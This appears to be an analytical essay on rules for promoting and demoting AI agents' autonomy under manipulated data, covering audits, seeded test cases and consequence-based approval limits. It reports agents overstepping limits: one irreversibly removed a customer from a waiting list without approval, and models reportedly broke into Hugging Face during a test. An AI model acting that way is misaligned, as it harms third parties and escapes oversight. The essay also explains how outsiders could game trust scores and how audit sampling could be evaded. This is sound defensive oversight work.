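Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egypt had repeatedly called up and released reservists that year, by common accounts about twenty times, and it described its autumn build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. Egypt intended at least some of this to deceive Israel, though historians disagree about how much the deception achieved. On the day before the attack, Israel's Military Intelligence still rated the probability of war as low.

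Israel had been through a similar scare in the spring. The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a higher and more expensive state of readiness, although Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, thought war was unlikely. No attack came. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, claimed in his memoir *In Search of Identity* that the spring preparations had been a deliberate deception. He had an obvious reason to say so after surprising Israel, and whether he seriously considered attacking that spring remains in dispute.

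Michael Handel, in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), put considerable weight on false alarms. Mobilising reserves is expensive, and each unnecessary mobilisation makes the next one harder to justify. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts much more of the blame on individuals. In his account, Zeira and some senior analysts clung to the theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had acquired long-range aircraft and missiles. Zeira also let his superiors believe that a secret listening system was running when it was not.

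Zeira already thought war unlikely before the spring alarm proved false, so the false alarm can't have given him that opinion, which counts against a simple cry-wolf explanation. But the quiet spring made him look right, and this better track record gave his colleagues more reason to defer to him in the autumn.

By signal detection theory, part of the mistake was reasonable. If an army mobilises about twenty times without going to war, another mobilisation is weak evidence of an attack, and analysts are right to discount it. But in the last two days before the war, the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which had not happened during the earlier exercises. Repeated mobilisations can't explain why anyone would discount the evacuation. The mobilisations probably made the Israeli response slower and more reluctant, but Bar-Joseph's explanation fits the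 final days better.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback between longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. False alarms also rose, as the theory would predict if the bursts changed people's beliefs about how common targets were, not their skill at finding them. Planted test cases in a reviewer's queue may work similarly.

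Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence influenced them more than reward when the two conflicted.

Researchers have also given people false feedback, for example by telling them that they had missed targets when there was nothing to find. This made them more willing to report a target, but the size of the effect is hard to control. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated breast-screening task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report a target. An organisation that did this to its own reviewers would also put false verdicts into their records, and the reviewers might stop believing its feedback once they found out.

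In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a way to reduce automation complacency, using the same kind of flight simulator as the 1993 study. They handed the automated task back to the volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the machine took over again, people caught significantly more of its failures than before. This approach is more practical than varying a machine's reliability, which the 1993 result might suggest, because few organisations would deliberately make a good system worse. A short, scheduled reduction in an AI system's autonomy might therefore be useful even when the system has made no errors, because it gives reviewers practice at the job they are supposed to be checking.

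Training can also include failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice significantly more than those who had only been told it could fail. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the researchers concluded that such training might not be enough on its own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend further measures for people who supervise AI agents, such as rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not measure how well they work.

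Aviation offers a remedy that doesn't depend on people staying alert. The terrain warning system has a basic mode, which measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, and a look-ahead mode, which uses satellite data. Spoofing affects only the look-ahead mode. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to agree before an approach how they will respond to each kind of warning, and to obey every basic warning immediately.

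## Rules for promotion and demotion under manipulated data

A track record justifies more autonomy only if its verdicts are true, somebody would have noticed any failures, future cases resemble past ones, and the standard of judgement has stayed fixed. An outsider who supplies the data can undermine all four premises. No single rule protects them all, so an organisation needs several, each with its own gap:

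| Rule | Premise it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of closed cases | Somebody notices failures | Rare failures |
| Auditors who use separate evidence | Verdicts are true | Events that left no separate evidence |
| Test cases with known answers | The standard stays fixed | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| A separate record for each kind of work | Future cases resemble past ones | New conditions within the same kind of work |
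| Limits set by consequence | None, but they limit the harm if a premise is false | Small actions that add up |

### Random audits

Wrongful closures stay hidden because nobody has a reason to reopen them. Random audits can uncover them by giving each case the AI system closes a fixed probability of going to an auditor, who decides it afresh.

If the audit rate is a and the system has wrongly closed k cases, the chance of auditing at least one of them is

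1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of closures are audited, the chance of catching at least one wrongful closure is 64 per cent when there are 20 and 95 per cent when there are 60. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. The last column below gives the chance if the auditor recognises only half.

| Wrongful closures | 1% audited | 5% audited | 5% audited, half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
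| 1 | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 78% |

Audits are therefore much better at revealing a pattern of failure than at stopping a particular intrusion. At a 5 per cent audit rate, an average of 19 wrongful closures go undetected before an audit finds one, and an intruder who needs only one alert closed has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding an audit.

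These audits also take a lot of staff time. The average organisation in the Ponemon survey gets 4,330 alerts a day and has seven people to handle them. If an AI system closed 90 per cent of those alerts, auditing 5 per cent of the closures would mean about 195 audits a day. At ten minutes each, that would keep four of the seven people busy full-time. A 1 per cent audit would take less than one person's day, but about 300 wrongful closures would have to build up before it had a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

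The score should also use only the audited cases. If the organisation audits one closure in 20, each mistake it finds represents about 20 in the full record. If all 195 audits in a day are clean, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or about 60 wrongful closures. After 30 such days, the upper limit falls to 0.05 per cent, or about two a day. But that is an average over the month, and an attacker may be active for only one afternoon.

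The audit rate can vary between groups of closures. An organisation might audit 20 per cent of closures that involve its payroll servers and 2 per cent of the rest, then correct for the difference by counting each mistake found in the first group 5 times and each mistake found in the second 50 times. This works because the organisation knows the probability of each check, which it doesn't when reviewers reopen whatever looks odd to them. The rate should never be zero for any group, because the audits would then provide no evidence about that group.

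The audit sample has to be unpredictable. If auditors check every twentieth case, an outsider who works out the pattern could keep misleading cases out of the sample, making the audited cases look better than the rest. Auditors should also wait to draw the sample until the system and any reviewer have finished with the cases, so that neither takes extra care over the ones that will be audited.

The auditor should be independent of the normal queue, because people who have to clear it are short of time, and every mistake they find creates more work for them and their colleagues. Auditors should also reach their own verdict before they see the system's verdict or summary. Where possible, they should check evidence that the outsider did not write, for example by examining the affected machine, since even a 100 per cent audit of a misleading log may find nothing wrong.

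### Test cases with known answers

An organisation can also plant, or "seed", cases whose answers it already knows. An outsider can't influence these verdicts, because the organisation wrote both the case and the answer.

The best evidence on seeded cases comes from airports. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent of them. A screener who reports a threat learns immediately whether it was a test. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 text in which Broadbent discusses similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of the inserted threats must take more training and pass a test before they return to work, which is much like demoting an AI system.

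Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores predict how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. For a screener with the average success rate of 79 per cent, that would mean a rate of about 85 per cent.

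The scores needed a lot of data, however. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. This share is called the reliability of the test. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long raises the reliability to

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from 100 images to 400 would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person being scored. As scores rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them saw.

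An AI system can take hundreds of tests in a day, so the quality of the tests is a bigger problem than their number. The airport results are less encouraging on quality, because screeners found a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real threats used in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90 per cent to find 90 per cent of actual threats.

One likely reason is that many inserted images look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the image had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or because no attacker would hide a weapon there. The figure was 65 per cent when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray,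 but 8 per cent when it placed the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the tests are still useful, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they worry that screeners may learn to look for flaws in the image instead of for weapons.

An AI system could do the same without intending to cheat. If every seeded alert came from the same test account, a system that learns from past cases might start escalating alerts from that account. It might also remember individual cases. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether their screeners' scores rose because the screeners had become more skilled or because they had seen the images before, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

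To find out whether a standard has moved, an organisation should give the same seeded cases in January and June, but repeated cases are the easiest to recognise. It could reserve a small set for rare repeat tests, write new cases for everything else, and keep both out of the system's training data and memory.

The airport scores also count only hits, so a screener who reported every bag would get a perfect score, as would a triage system that escalated every alert. A fair set therefore needs harmless cases that look suspicious as well as attacks that look harmless.

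Even a good set contains only attacks that its creators thought of. This gap is serious because the detection software in Canale's simulation missed many unfamiliar attacks. Airports address it by also running covert tests, which Buser and colleagues say inserted images can't replace. A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including searches by hand. The equivalent in a SOC is an exercise in which a hired team stages an attack. It also tests the detector, whereas a seeded alert tests only what happens after the detector raises an alert.

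### Matching the record to the new work

Audits and seeded cases provide little evidence about work the system hasn't done yet. The simplest protection is to keep a separate record for each kind of work and use it to grant autonomy only for that kind. A system that has closed 3,000 phishing reports correctly would still start with little autonomy for firewall changes. Promotions can also expire after a fixed period, or whenever the organisation changes the underlying model, unless recent evidence supports renewing them.

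An organisation can make a score harder for one outsider to move by limiting the share of cases in each record that come from any one source and by scoring over a longer window. Both measures work in much the same way for a detector that relearns what is normal. But a longer window also lets old successes hide a recent decline for longer, so the organisation could use a long window to decide on promotion and a short one to decide on demotion.

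### The dilemma of demotion

An organisation that demotes a system slowly can let a failing system do harm for longer, but one that demotes it at the first alarm gives anyone who can cause alarms some control over whether the system works.

Suppose an alarm suggests that a system has failed. Let q be the chance that it really has, H the harm a failing system would do before an investigation ends, and D the cost of having people do its work in the meantime. Demoting it at once is the cheaper choice, on average, when

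qH > D

If H is 20 times D, the organisation should demote the system whenever q is above 5 per cent. The decision is easy when half of all alarms reflect real failures. If an outsider causes so many false alarms that only one in 100 is real, the organisation should leave the system in place under the same rule. The attacker gains either way, because the organisation will react slowly to the real failure if it follows the rule, and will repeatedly lose a working system if it demotes at every alarm instead.

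Attacks of this kind are well established in security research, and Huang and colleagues describe one on a spam filter. False terrain warnings had the same effect on airline crews, apparently by accident.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied attacks meant to make people stop trusting an AI system. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of a model that was normally 96 per cent accurate. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five photographs so that the model would get them wrong. In the next ten, they altered none and the model was always right, so any reluctance to follow it was a mistake.

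People followed the model less in those ten tasks if its earlier errors had come on birds they could confidently identify themselves. This effect was small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the model, and the difference in the trust people reported was not statistically significant. The size of the model's errors had no significant effect. Every group saw some attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced trust overall.

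The result is still a reason not to base demotion on reviewers' impressions. People judge a system partly by the mistakes they happen to notice, and errors are easier to notice on easy cases than on hard ones. A random audit gives both kinds of error their proper weight.

*Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI advice, points out that some attacks limit themselves, because once people stop relying on a model, its errors can no longer affect their decisions. That is reassuring if the attacker wants people to follow bad advice, but an attacker who wants the system out of use has succeeded. Trust can also stay too high. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examines attacks that keep people relying on a model's wrong answer by changing only how the explanation presents it. An outsider who can only send data would have to influence that explanation indirectly.

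An organisation could ease the dilemma by separating a temporary pause from a demotion. After an alarm, it could immediately suspend the few permissions that could do serious harm, leave the rest in place, and change the score only if an investigation finds that the system made a mistake. A false alarm would then slow work for some hours, rather than leaving the system to earn back a lost level over weeks.

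Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, considers a similar idea in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. He proposes six levels of autonomy, from 0 (the AI only gives advice) to 5 (it sets its own goals). A system at Level 3 acts alone within set boundaries. Reavis asks whether it should drop automatically to Level 1, where a person approves every action, when someone detects an anomaly or during a security incident. He leaves the question open and notes that such a rule adds complexity.

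A pause doesn't remove the dilemma, because people still have to do the suspended work and frequent pauses would amount to a demotion. The pause also has to be quick, since Singh's result favours approval that the organisation can revoke. None of these sources tested a pause against someone who triggers alarms on purpose.

### Limits set by consequence

The alternative to trusting a record is to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, however good the record is. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anybody could undo it. In Reavis's example, a system may approve expenses of up to $1,000 but must refer anything larger to a person.

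A strong argument for these limits is that they need none of the four premises. An outsider who has corrupted every verdict in the record still can't unlock an action that no record unlocks. The limits also work against failures that involve no attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, warned the public about an AI agent that had found an unintended way to do what its user asked. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. A long record of successful bookings would not have prevented this, but an approval step for irreversible actions might have.

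The main argument for relying on the record is that human approval takes a lot of staff time. If a system asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes five minutes, the organisation needs two people who do almost nothing else. Tired reviewers also approve requests without reading them, and then the organisation is paying for checks that nobody does. Delay can also do harm. In Canale's simulation, the SOC contained attacks about three times as fast when the model could act alone, although it contained far fewer of them. While a request to isolate a machine waits for approval, an intruder may be copying files, and nobody can undo that. Fixed limits also treat competent and incompetent systems alike, which gives an organisation little reason to find out which kind it has.

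A simple calculation shows where each approach works best. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, s the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop, and c the cost of one approval, including the delay. Approval is worth its cost when

spL > c

Suppose an approval costs $10 and reviewers stop every mistake. An organisation that cautiously sets p at the upper bound from a clean record would get these results:

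| Clean cases, chosen at random | Upper bound on p | Approval is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | $10 million |

For mistakes that cost little, a few hundred well-checked cases can justify dropping the approval step. For a mistake that would cost $10 million, the organisation would need millions of clean cases, which few systems will ever have. The bound also applies only to randomly chosen cases, not to cases an outsider picks. The harm a mistake could cause should therefore set a ceiling on autonomy for each kind of action, and the track record should determine only how far below that ceiling a system works.

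Irreversible actions aren't always obvious. Anyone can reopen a closed alert, but almost nobody does, and by the time somebody looks again the intruder may have finished. Closing a serious alert should therefore count as a high-consequence action, as it does under the fixed limits on a triage model in Canale's pipeline. Small actions can also add up. A system that may approve $1,000 at a time could approve $100,000 in a hundred steps, so it needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each action.

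### What official guidance recommends

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance that endorses graduated autonomy by name. The agencies advise organisations to increase an agent's independence in steps and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw its access. They also recommend trust scores that fall after anomalous behaviour, and automatic restrictions on an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected.

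The agencies favour basing the need for human approval on an action's consequences. They say a person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent carries them out. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice would have little use for the top tier of the AWS scheme.

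The agencies' monitoring advice would protect some of the premises. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs that the agents can't write to. That stops an agent from rewriting its record, but an outsider's words can still enter the logs through normal logging.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed the subject again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It advised organisations to increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature, and to make sure people can review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary.

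OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a top ten for agentic applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes two entries that are relevant to track records. "Memory and context poisoning" covers corrupted stored data that influences an agent's later behaviour, and "human-agent trust exploitation" covers attacks that exploit people's excessive trust in agents. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Under that principle, an agent with a good record should be promoted only if its task requires the extra autonomy.

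The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025. It gives defenders standard terms for poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, and describes ways to reduce attacks. It does not set out rules for granting an AI system more authority.

The joint guidance comes closest to a design for promotion and demotion, but it leaves out much of what such a design needs. The six agencies warn about poisoned training data and hostile instructions but don't discuss an outsider who influences the trust score itself. They recommend lowering trust after anomalies without considering that someone might cause anomalies to get trust lowered. They don't say how many cases should support a promotion, and they don't mention random audits of closed cases or seeded tests in live work. They advise reviewers to prioritise high-risk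 incidents, including those in which a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it directs reviewers to cases that somebody has already noticed, so a wrongful closure that looked routine would be near the bottom of the list.
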